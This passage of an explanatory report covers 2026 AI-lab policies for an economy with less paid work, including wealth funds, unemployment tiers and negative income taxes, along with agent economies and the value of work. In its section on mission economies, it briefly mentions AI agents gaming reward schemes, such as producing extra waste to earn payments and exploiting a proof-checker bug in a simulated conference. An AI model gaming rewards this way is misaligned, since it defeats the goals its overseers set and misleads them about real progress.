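Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If AI cut the remaining 20 days to 10 the next year and to 5 the year after, the project could run 10 and then 20 times as fast as at the start. Their conclusion is convincing for tasks that need only a better program, but harder to accept for a drug trial or a chip factory, where each further reduction in time may be more difficult than the last.

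AI researchers need chips to run experiments and data to train models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on either could slow software progress. Epoch AI also points to delays from research that has to happen in sequence, however many AI researchers a lab can run.

Nobody has established whether the real economy meets the condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) leaves it to future work to estimate a version of the condition that includes economic feedback. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI has automated AI research. That paper suggests separating the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. A lab could double AI's research output per unit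 of computing power without changing the share of tasks it can do, and the remaining human tasks would then matter more.

The labs are best placed to collect both numbers. Anthropic's figure of six agent hours for every employee hour measures neither, because an agent can work for hours on tasks that add nothing to research. The figure also covers work on sales and contracts, not only programming.

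## Three labs' policies for an economy with less paid work, April to September 2026

Economists don't know whether automated research will make growth explosive, but AI could reduce the demand for human work long before they find out. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two researchers at Google DeepMind published policies for an economy that needs less human work. All of them want the state to be ready to support many more people, but they differ on whether people should mainly receive an income or own part of the economy that produces it.

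### OpenAI's wealth fund

OpenAI was the first of the three labs to publish, releasing *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on 6 April. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Sam Altman told Axios that the 13-page document was a starting point, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI's most ambitious idea is a public wealth fund, which holds investments that the state owns on behalf of its citizens. AI companies would supply part of the initial money. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The Decoder points out that OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to finance the fund.

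That is a large gap, because a fund must be enormous to replace wages. A $1 trillion fund that earned 4 percent a year and paid it all out would give each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States about $150 a year. To pay each of them $12,000 a year, the amount participants in OpenResearch's cash trial received, the fund would need $81 trillion, more than twice US GDP in 2030 under the mildest of Anthropic's scenarios.

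Somebody would have to give up that wealth. If AI companies gave the fund new shares, their existing shareholders would own a smaller part of each company. If the government bought the shares, taxpayers would pay a price that already reflected what investors expected from AI. The fund would then earn only an ordinary return, unless AI proved more profitable than investors had thought. It would do best if it started early or received its shares as gifts.

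Altman now prefers ownership to a basic income, although he helped pay for a basic-income trial. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him as wanting "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which would become more valuable over time.

### OpenAI's proposals for taxes, benefits and working hours

OpenAI also wants to protect the revenue that pays for pensions and health care as income shifts from wages to capital. Its suggestions, quoted in Fortune (2026), include higher taxes on corporate income and on the richest people's capital gains (the profit from selling assets such as shares). It also suggests exploring "taxes related to automated labor".

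To tax automated labour, a government has to define it. Suppose one accounting firm replaces its clerks with AI agents, and a new competitor uses the same agents but has never employed a clerk. Taxing only the first firm would punish it for having had staff, but taxing both would be close to taxing software. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on unusually high profits from AI, with the money returned to workers through tax credits. The government wouldn't have to decide which tasks count as automated, though it would still have to work out which profits came from AI.

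Particle News reports that OpenAI's proposed safety net would automatically expand unemployment benefits and wage insurance when job losses caused by AI passed preset thresholds. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Workers wouldn't have to wait for politicians to agree on emergency help. But somebody would have to determine which losses AI had caused, and a company that cuts staff in a recession while installing AI may not know how many of the cuts were due to AI.

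OpenAI suggests that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay. Someone who moves from 40 hours to 32 has to produce 25 percent more per hour to get the same amount done. If AI makes that possible, an employer with five workers could instead dismiss one, keep the other four on 40 hours, and get the same work done for one less salary. Companies may therefore not keep the shorter week after a trial unless workers can bargain for it or the law requires it. OpenAI also proposes incentives for companies to keep and train their workers.

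Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* describes benefits that workers could take from one job to the next. It also lists a "right to AI" for schools and a rule that data centres pay their own energy costs. Other proposals, meant to make institutions more resilient, include plans for containing a rogue AI system and, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), faster expansion of the electricity grid.

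OpenAI invited comments and offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun choosing grant recipients. A grant of that size could pay for a good study of a tax proposal, but not for a trial like OpenResearch's.

### The ideas Anthropic started from

Anthropic had started collecting ideas earlier. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents nine, most of them from outside economists and policy experts. The company grouped them by how badly AI might disrupt work, and did not necessarily endorse them. In June 2026 it grouped its own proposals in a similar way in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and a longer policy framework.

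| Disruption | Ideas from October 2025 | Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (about 5% unemployment in the 2026 version) | Grants for training at work, tax breaks for retraining, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed jobs, tax credits for keeping staff, better job matching |
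| Serious (about 10%) | Aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI, taxes on AI use or computing power | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Extreme (unprecedented unemployment) | National wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, a low tax on business wealth | Lasting income replacement, possibly through a basic income, a wealth fund or shared equity, and new sources of tax revenue |

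Some of the 2025 ideas were quite small. Mittal and Manning's programme for workers displaced by automation would start at about $700 million a year, or $700 each if a million people lost their jobs. They designed it to grow with the number of people who needed it, and suggested taxing the AI revenue of very large companies to pay for an expansion.

The taxes on AI use are more original. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and a token tax is a charge on each purchase of tokens. *Token Taxes* argues that such a tax would raise money where people use AI, wherever the data centre is. Inspectors would first check token counts without access to the model, and could later examine the system itself. One weakness is that a thousand tokens of idle chat could be taxed as much as a thousand that help to design a drug.

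Korinek and his colleague Lee Lockwood think the best tax would change as AI develops. A token tax could work while people do most of the consuming. If AI systems became major consumers, for instance by buying computing power to run more AI systems, a tax on the hardware might work better. It would discourage some useful investment, but there might be little else left to tax. Anthropic said such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits.

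### What Anthropic would do at 5 and 10 percent unemployment

Anthropic (2026) wants governments to do three things whatever happens: collect better data on AI and jobs, partly by requiring AI labs to report it; set up a small unit to interpret the data and warn of trouble; and repair the systems that deliver benefits. During the pandemic, many American states took months to pay emergency unemployment benefits and made billions of dollars of improper payments.

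At 5 percent unemployment the economy would look normal, though workers might be changing jobs faster than they could learn new skills. Anthropic's main proposal at this level is to extend the investment accounts that the American government now opens for newborns, first to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic would also let them hold shares in AI companies.

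Such accounts grow slowly. A government deposit of $1,000 earning 7 percent a year would grow to about $3,400 after 18 years and $15,000 after 40. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, and says they therefore have to start before the disruption is visible. But a 50-year-old clerk who loses her job in 2030 would get very little from one, however early the programme began.

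Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for the other measures at this level is uneven. American studies of wage insurance found that it got people back to work and could pay for itself, while Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. Older government retraining schemes have a mixed record, but shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes. Tax credits for keeping staff can save jobs in a crisis, but they can also keep weak companies alive.

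At 10 percent, unemployment insurance becomes the priority. Anthropic would extend benefits automatically in every state when unemployment is high, because the present triggers take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Research that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits in the last two crises did little to stop people from looking for work. People who had used up their insurance would get monthly payments for basic needs, and larger ones if they took work in fields short of staff, such as nursing or child care. Young people who had searched for a first job without finding one would get the same payments.

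Anthropic would also support rules to slow the displacement of workers if it exceeded what the economy could absorb. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic expects a company that holds back alone to lose out to competitors, so the rules would have to apply to every company.

### What an unemployment rate can miss

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger because governments measure it regularly and most people understand it. It also avoids the difficulty in OpenAI's scheme of deciding which jobs AI destroyed. But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 10 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 5 of them stop looking, the rate falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent (5 in 95), a normal level, although nobody has found a job.

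Anthropic therefore tells governments to watch labour market participation, wages and the labour share too. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If they made up half of the labour force and 5 percent of other workers were unemployed, the overall rate would be about 12 percent. That is only slightly above Anthropic's level for a serious recession, even though the labour share has fallen by a quarter in the scenario. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* would instead trigger its surcharge with a combination of signals, such as rapid investment in AI, concentrated gains in share prices and a falling labour share.

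The unemployment rate also can't show how long a problem will last. American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and later fell without any lasting loss of demand for human work. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one, because they strengthen the link between income and employment when people may need income without a job. For example, a tax credit for keeping staff gives nothing to someone no company wants to hire. Anthropic expects some of its earlier measures to be phased out if unemployment heads towards unprecedented levels, but officials would have to make that decision before they could tell whether the crisis was temporary or permanent.

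In the worst case, support would have to become permanent for a large share of the workforce. Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers for this case, and it offers options more than a plan. Its detailed recommendations cover only AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, and the framework leaves much of the post-AGI problem to research by the Anthropic Institute.

### How DeepMind's researchers compared 24 policies

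Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas assess 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation in their research paper *Economic Policy for AGI*. Their scenarios range from mild disruption, in which people take somewhat longer to find new jobs, to a theoretical limit at which the economy needs no human labour. They recommend introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre and targeted industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) alongside it.

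Their shorter essay of the same name was among the first on the DeepMind Institute's website. In it Jacobs and Imas discuss eleven policies under four headings:

- Agency and democratic empowerment: how much control people keep over their own lives and their government. Shares that people own might do better here than a payment that a minister can stop.
- Welfare and resilience: how far a policy protects living standards, including during a sudden shock.
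- Feasibility and implementation: whether a government could pass the policy and run it. A bigger unemployment benefit is easier to introduce than a new kind of property.
- Durability across scenarios: whether the policy still works if AI changes the economy much more, or much less, than expected. Retraining would do badly if there were no jobs to train for.

The paper calls its approach a "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, regret is the gap between how well a choice turns out and how well the best choice for those circumstances would have done. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 10:

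| | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | Almost no paid work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Basic income | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

Retraining is best if disruption is mild, but it scores 8 points less than a basic income if paid work nearly disappears. The negative income tax is best in only one scenario, but it is never more than 3 points behind the best policy. Choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest is sensible when nobody can assign probabilities to the scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues declined to assign any to theirs. However, small changes in the scores can change the choice. If the negative income tax scored 4 instead of 6 in the last scenario, its largest regret would be 5, and the basic income would be the choice.

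### How far to trust scores from AI evaluators

This sensitivity matters because AI agents did the scoring, in what Jacobs and Imas describe as an automated, multi-agent evaluation. In such evaluations, several agents typically assess the same option, sometimes in different roles, and a program combines their judgments. Using agents is practical because scoring 24 policies on four criteria in three scenarios takes 288 judgments. A panel of economists would be slow and might gradually change how it applied the criteria, whereas agents can repeat the whole exercise in an afternoon with different assumptions.

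Adding agents doesn't make the result reliable if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent's score is typically off by 2 points. The average of 100 agents would be off by about 0.2 if their errors were independent, but by about 1.4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and using a million agents would hardly reduce that. Copies of one model share their training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Assigning them different roles may help somewhat, but a copy playing a trade unionist still has only the model's information about trade unionists.

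The training data could also favour particular answers. Economists have written about negative income taxes since the mid-20th century, often with approval, and much less about giving every citizen shares in AI companies. A model might score a negative income tax higher because its training data contains more arguments for it. Everything in that data about how people respond to taxes and benefits comes from economies that needed human workers, so the model's scores for an economy without them can't be based on experience.

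To check the agents' scores, economists could score the same policies without seeing them, and researchers could repeat the exercise with other companies' models. Researchers could also test whether the agents can predict how people react to cash payments by having them forecast the results of trials that ended after their training. None of these checks would test the scores for an economy in which paid work has almost disappeared. For that case, the scores are a systematic summary of existing arguments, and the recommendation should be judged by the arguments for a negative income tax.

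### A negative income tax in round numbers

A negative income tax pays people who earn little and shrinks as they earn more. It needs two numbers, a guaranteed amount for people who earn nothing and a rate at which the payment falls:

payment = guarantee − rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50 percent, the payment reaches zero when someone earns $24,000:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
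|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

People are always better off if they earn more, but they keep only half of each extra dollar until their earnings reach $24,000. Reducing payments more slowly as earnings rise would let people keep more, but it would cost the state more because people with higher incomes would also receive payments.

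A basic income can have the same effect. The state could pay everyone $12,000 and collect a 50 percent tax on the first $24,000 of earnings. Someone who earned $60,000 would then receive $12,000 and pay it back. But the state would have to collect and pay out far more money, and people would receive the full amount immediately, without first showing that their income had fallen. That could matter to someone who loses a job in January if the tax office otherwise bases payments on the previous year's income.

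The attraction of the negative income tax is that it is cheap while most people have jobs and expands without a new law when they lose them. The expansion is expensive, though. This table shows the cost in an invented country of 100 adults:

| | Most people work | Half earn nothing | Nobody earns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who earn nothing | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Adults who earn $12,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
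| Adults who earn $60,000 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Cost of the payments | $240,000 | $720,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total wages | $4,440,000 | $2,040,000 | $0 |
| Cost as a share of wages | 5% | 35% | No wages to tax |

The cost triples while total wages fall by more than half. A government could pay for the negative income tax from wages in the first case, but in the second it would have to tax the remaining workers very heavily or find the money elsewhere. In the last case everybody receives $12,000, so the scheme becomes a basic income that the government could fund only from capital.

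Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.2 trillion. That would be about 10 percent of GDP in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030. In their extreme scenario, it would be 7 percent of GDP, or 13 percent of capital owners' income. So a rich, automated economy could afford the payment if the government could tax capital. But $12,000 is below the American poverty line for a person living alone, and paying each adult $60,000 would take more than a third of GDP even in the extreme scenario.

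### Whether the payments would discourage work

*UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), a commentary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, states the usual complaint about such schemes in its title. OpenResearch's trial found a modest fall in work, but its payments didn't shrink when people earned more. Payments under a negative income tax would shrink, which would further discourage work, so the trial may understate how much such a tax would reduce it.

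Economists have another reason to hesitate while jobs exist. In *Transfers, taxes, and tax credits for those on low incomes*, Moffitt (2023) describes research by Emmanuel Saez on when a state should subsidise low wages. If many people without jobs would take one for somewhat more money, the best policy can be to top up the earnings of the lowest-paid and give only a little to people who don't work. A scheme that added 40 cents to every dollar of low earnings would draw people into jobs, whereas a negative income tax makes it easier not to work.

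Wage subsidies are probably the better policy if AI disrupts work mildly, and a negative income tax if the disruption is severe and jobs disappear. A subsidy of 40 cents per dollar earned pays nothing to somebody who earns nothing, and a state has little reason to push people into work that AI does better. Jacobs and Imas's case for a negative income tax depends on how much a government values having a system in place before it knows how severe the disruption will be.

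### Tabarrok's case that compensation is affordable

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says he thinks the labs' economists make the task look harder than it is. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations in their extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, which they consider unprecedented. Tabarrok points out that total wages barely fall in that scenario, so most of the problem is a shift in pay from some workers to others. Over ten years, much of the adjustment can happen without anyone retraining, as accountants retire and young people become nurses.

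He also thinks governments could help workers by taxing consumption instead of wages. In the long run, workers' share of spending tends to match their share of income, so with a labour share of 45 percent, they would pay 45 cents of each dollar raised by a consumption tax. Replacing a dollar of wage tax with a dollar of consumption tax would therefore leave workers 55 cents better off without reducing government revenue. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give workers 2.75 percent of GDP. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, the consumption tax on Anthropic's 2025 list, but the United States does not.

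Moving taxes from wages to consumption works well for the scenarios' 2030 economy and less well for one with hardly any wages. With a 30 percent tax on wages and a labour share of 45 percent, moving the whole tax would give workers about $7.40 of every $100 of national income. At a labour share of 10 percent, they would gain 90 cents on each dollar moved, but the wage tax would raise only $3 of every $100, so they would gain $2.70 in total. People without earnings would gain nothing from lower wage taxes and would pay more for what they bought.

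Tabarrok's examples of rapid spending are encouraging, but the spending was temporary. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-time compensation to slave owners in the nineteenth century came to roughly 5 percent. Permanent unemployment would require similar spending every year.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, goes further and argues that no new policies need to be invented. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, and welfare states already have ways to support them. More productive technology would make that easier. He is right that much of what the labs propose already exists in some country. But pension systems rely on workers' contributions, and the harder question for the labs is what happens when there are few workers.

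Cash also doesn't replace everything people get from a job. The Economic Security Project, an American non-profit, supports an income floor for displaced workers, but it also wants more public health care because most insured Americans under 65 get their coverage through an employer. It warns against using cash payments to justify replacing people, or as a substitute for giving workers a say in how their employers adopt AI.

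### Income that the state can stop, assets that people can lose

If human labour loses most of its value, a basic income depends on a state that goes on paying it. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison of the alternatives. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange them by how much control people would have over the machines and companies that produce most of the income:

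1. Philanthropy. The owners give money away because they want to, or because other owners expect it. Everyone else controls nothing.
2. Basic income. People receive cash, and their only control over companies is through voting for the governments that tax and regulate them.
3. A public wealth fund. The state is a shareholder, so it can vote on how companies behave and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad.
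4. Universal basic capital. Each citizen owns assets, such as shares, and receives the dividends without going through the state.
5. Universal basic capital with kill switches. Citizens can also physically shut down some of the machines they own.

The last one is deliberately extreme. Workers can strike because an employer needs them, and a switch that disables important infrastructure would give people similar leverage after their labour had lost its value. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such devices could be immensely dangerous.

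They also treat the fear that states will abandon their citizens with some caution. Rich countries pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value, and these payments won't necessarily end. But pensioners today can vote, have working children who expect a pension of their own, and live in countries that still need most adults to work. Their example shows that a state can go on supporting people it doesn't need while it depends on others, but not what it would do if it needed hardly anyone.

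Owning assets gives people a stronger position but also carries risks. People short of money might sell their shares to richer buyers, and after enough sales ownership would be as concentrated as before. The state could forbid sales, but then people couldn't use their main asset in an emergency. Anthropic's accounts already have this problem, because the company wants people to be able to withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and each withdrawal reduces their stake in later growth.

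A government can also seize assets, or tax the dividends until little is left. People still rely on courts to protect their property, so basic capital reduces their dependence on the state without ending it. Its advantage is mostly political, because seizing shares from millions of people would be more visible than letting a cash payment fall behind prices for twenty years.

A simpler objection to giving out capital is that people with a large enough basic income could buy their own. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might give it out anyway. People may save too little because they are used to living from wages. If a few owners controlled most of the machines, they could threaten everyone's political freedom, so each person's shares also protect other people. And a large fund can make investments that small savers can't, and vote as one shareholder on their behalf.

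OpenAI's fund is close to the third arrangement on the list, though citizens would get their returns in cash. Anthropic's accounts are a small version of the fourth. Jacobs and Imas's negative income tax has the same weakness as a basic income. A country could combine these policies, using cash to support people immediately while their assets grew. This would also give people some protection if one part failed, since they would keep their shares if a government cut the payments.

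None of these schemes controls how much people's money will buy. The blog Continuations argues that a negative income tax or basic income must be combined with competition. If a handful of companies sold most AI services, they could keep the savings from automation as profit, and households with a guaranteed income would still pay high prices. Competition would also lower the profits that a wealth fund depended on, so a government that owned large stakes in AI companies would have a reason to tolerate monopolies.

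### Where the three labs agree and differ

OpenAI and Anthropic published their documents as companies, and Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. Essays from the DeepMind Institute don't represent Google's position, so the DeepMind column shows only what two of the lab's economists think.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Jacobs and Imas, Google DeepMind | Do they agree? |
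|---|---|---|---|---|
| How firm are the proposals? | Exploratory ideas | Recommendations for 5% and 10% unemployment, options beyond that | A research recommendation | No |
| When should support grow? | When job losses from AI pass set thresholds | Mainly as unemployment rises | In phases | Yes on stages, no on the trigger |
| What supports people who lose their jobs? | Larger unemployment benefits and wage insurance | Longer unemployment insurance, then lasting income replacement | A negative income tax | Yes on an income, no on its form |
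| How do people share in AI's profits? | A public wealth fund that pays citizens | Individual accounts now, perhaps a wealth fund or shared equity later | Mainly through the negative income tax | Only OpenAI and Anthropic make ownership central |
| What happens to paid work? | Trials of a 32-hour week, incentives to keep and train staff | Training, job matching, tax credits for keeping staff | Targeted industrial policy | Yes, all would still support it |
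| Where does the money come from? | More tax on capital, perhaps on automated labour; the fund's financing is open | New taxes in the worst case, not yet chosen | Tax measures are among the 24 policies compared | OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to need new revenue |

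## Work, law and societies of AI agents: the DeepMind Institute and related research

The labs' economic proposals would mostly help people pay for things. A country that adopted all of them would still have to work out what people should do with their time if they had no jobs, and who is responsible when AI agents cause harm. Google DeepMind's researchers have begun to write about such questions, partly through the DeepMind Institute.

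### What the DeepMind Institute publishes

The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September 2026 with four essays and an introduction by its three directors. Legg, the managing editor, directs it with Hassabis and Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Jacobs and Imas's essay is on economic policy, and the other three are on monitoring an AI's reasoning, testing frontier models, and utopia. The directors wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus about AGI, and that researchers "will not always agree", as Curi reported.

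The number of essays the institute publishes is a poor measure of how much research the lab is doing, because the essays present arguments that people may have developed elsewhere. Hassabis first posted his essay on X, and Jacobs and Imas have also written a full research paper on their subject. Stephen Cave, who wrote the essay on utopia, works at Cambridge. A research team, by contrast, may spend years collecting data or building models to answer a question.

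### Markets in which AI agents trade

A year before the institute opened, seven of the lab's researchers described an economy in which AI agents buy and sell on their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. They classify such economies by whether somebody designed them and how easily events inside them can affect the human economy. The table gives an example of each type.

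| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| Emerges without a plan | People's assistants start buying from shops and from one another | Agents trade among themselves because people find it hard to deal with them |
| Designed on purpose | Agents use their own currency, which people can exchange for dollars under set rules | Developers test trading agents with play money before releasing them |

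The second distinction is a matter of degree. Tomašev and colleagues say a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents in it could not do anything for people.

They expect the top left case unless somebody intervenes. That case would expose ordinary people to any crisis among the agents. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute largely to automated trading. Agents that negotiate thousands of contracts a second could cause something similar in rents or food prices before anyone could react. A separate currency would contain some of the damage, because a crash would destroy agents' credits before it reached people's savings.

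No single company or government can decide how open the agent economy will be. A bank that refused to deal with agents might lose customers to other banks, and the economy would be almost as exposed as before. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard separation as a coordination problem, which makes an unplanned, open agent economy the likely result.

### Two travellers with unequal assistants

In one of their examples, two people's assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant can give up the booking in return for a payment in the agents' currency, which it can later spend on something that matters more to its user.

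This works well if the two sides are evenly matched. But early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and people with more money could buy better assistants. Agents also negotiate far more often than people do, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction based on the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each person's assistant gets the same amount of a special currency and uses it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer what another person ended up with to their own share, counting any unspent currency.

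As an invented example, Maya is rich and Tom is not. Both want the last hotel room for a week in August, and both could use a fast slot on a shared computer. If they paid in dollars, Maya could outbid Tom for both. Instead, each of them gets 100 credits. The items are worth different amounts to them:

| | Worth to Maya | Worth to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel room | 30 credits | 80 credits |
| Computer slot | 70 credits | 20 credits |

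A skilful assistant estimates its rival's highest bid and bids one credit more. Tom's assistant gets the room for 31 credits and Maya's gets the slot for 21. Tom then has 69 credits left and a room worth 80 to him, for a total of 149. Maya's slot and her remaining 79 credits would be worth only 99 to him. The totals are the same from Maya's side, so neither envies the other.

If Tom had a worse assistant, it might misjudge the competition and pay 95 credits for the room. He would end up with 80 plus 5, or 85, and would prefer what Maya has, so the result would fail the test even though both started with the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the auction does nothing for people who have no agent or don't want one to act for them.

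The credits also have to be hard to buy, because Maya would regain her old advantage if she could exchange dollars for them. A ban on exchanging them would prevent that, but it would also stop Tom from selling spare credits to pay his rent. This kind of auction is therefore better suited to sharing out a public resource, such as time on a government's computers, than to replacing ordinary markets.

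### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", which reward agents for progress towards a goal that society has chosen. The economist Mariana Mazzucato developed the idea for governments and companies. A government might, for example, pay agents to reduce plastic pollution. One agent could design a filter, another could find a factory to make it, and a third could plan the deliveries. The market would need a way to trace each agent's contribution and pay it a share.

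Existing mission-led policies have had mixed success. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics who say these policies can favour particular companies, rely too much on central planners, and harm other goals. Agents could also make it more common for participants to earn rewards without serving a policy's goal. Paying thousands of fast agents to pursue a goal is riskier when the goal is harder to measure. If a city paid for each tonne of plastic collected, an agent might earn more by arranging for people to produce extra waste. Agents at Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference took a similar shortcut by exploiting a bug in the proof checker.

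Researchers can study some of these dynamics on a small scale. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes an experimental design in which agents can produce things, make transfers, communicate and vote, but the rules don't require them to keep promises, share or cooperate. The researchers change one condition at a time. For example, they compare telling agents that their survival is at stake with letting them run out of energy. Such comparisons are useful because a language model might act like a trader only because its instructions read like a story about trade. An economy that appeared for that reason might behave very differently with real money.

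### AGI as a society of agents

Bratton and colleagues think AGI may arrive as a society of agents. They argue that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular bodies to human culture, were social, and that the next leap in intelligence will be too. According to Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), they observe that the best agents today already divide work among several models, and that a well-organised group can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model. Much of the group's intelligence would lie in its rules, procedures and feedback.

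The observation about today's agents is good evidence that organisation helps, but weaker evidence that it could produce AGI, because a group may share its members' weaknesses. For example, if none of the models can keep learning after training, putting another model in charge of them won't necessarily fix that.

The idea still matters for regulation. A government that required a licence for any model above a certain level of ability could miss AGI, because a company might assemble it from models below that level. Regulators would have to test the whole system, and retest it whenever the company added a tool or changed how the models worked together.

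### What people get from a job besides pay

If agents did most of the trading and producing, many people would lose more than a salary. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books, even after the library stopped charging for them. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and a reason to be active.

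The people of Marienthal were also very poor, so it is hard to tell how much of their apathy came from having no work and how much from having no money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without working, and a control group got neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than money alone. Two thirds of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

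This is strong evidence that a basic income wouldn't replace everything a job provides. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their time, so the experiment compares work with something close to idleness. It doesn't show that work is better than a life with money, friends, sport and a choir. OpenResearch's cash trial helps only a little more, because most of the recipients still had jobs.

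Retirement is a more encouraging comparison. Using German survey data, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found in *Changing Identity* that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Retiring changes little about how an unemployed person spends the day. Mainly, other people stop expecting them to look for a job. Part of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from breaking a social norm, and that part could fade if hardly anyone worked.

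Jahoda's other four goods would be harder to replace by changing people's attitudes. A sports club can provide company and a reason to get up on Saturday, but members can skip training when they don't feel like it. An employer expects people to turn up, and colleagues depend on them. Voluntary work that others rely on, such as coaching children or running a lifeboat, comes closer to a job. AI might make some of this work less necessary too, although parents may still prefer a human coach, as buyers in Imas's experiment paid more for a human artist's print.

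If 10 percent of people lost their jobs while everyone else kept working, those 10 percent would bear the full stigma of unemployment and find most of their friends busy during the day. Gradually cutting everyone's hours would spread the loss and give people time to build up other activities before they depended on them. This is an argument for a shorter working week, such as the 32 hours in OpenAI's proposals, even where it wouldn't save jobs.

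### Cave's cautious utopianism

How to spend a shorter week is part of a larger question about what people want AGI for. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that people need to decide how they want society to change, as well as avert an apocalypse. With the upheavals of the twentieth century in mind, he proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope", in which AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

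MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, similarly argues that improving the future matters as much as surviving to see it. If, to take invented numbers, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving and the future would then be 20 percent as good as it could be, the future's expected value is 18 percent of the maximum. Removing every risk of extinction would raise that to 20 percent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 36 percent.

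The calculation assumes that people could agree on what a better future is, which is the hardest part of any utopian programme. Some people would use the extra wealth from AI to work less, others to live longer or explore space, and a religious community might want as little change as possible. Humility is a good reason not to force one plan on everyone, but a government would still have to decide which of these aims should get land, energy or computing power when there isn't enough for all of them.

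One humble approach would be to try changes locally. A city could test a three-day week for five years and go back if people disliked it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think societies may have to decide early who owns the solar system's resources and whether AI systems can own property, and those decisions are much harder to reverse.

It also matters who gets to decide. Cave writes that "we must decide what transformations we want", but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, most people would have less influence over such decisions as institutions came to need them less. Debating utopia does little good if the people debating can't affect the outcome, so hope for a better future depends partly on protecting voters, courts and other checks on power.

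### Who is responsible for what agents do

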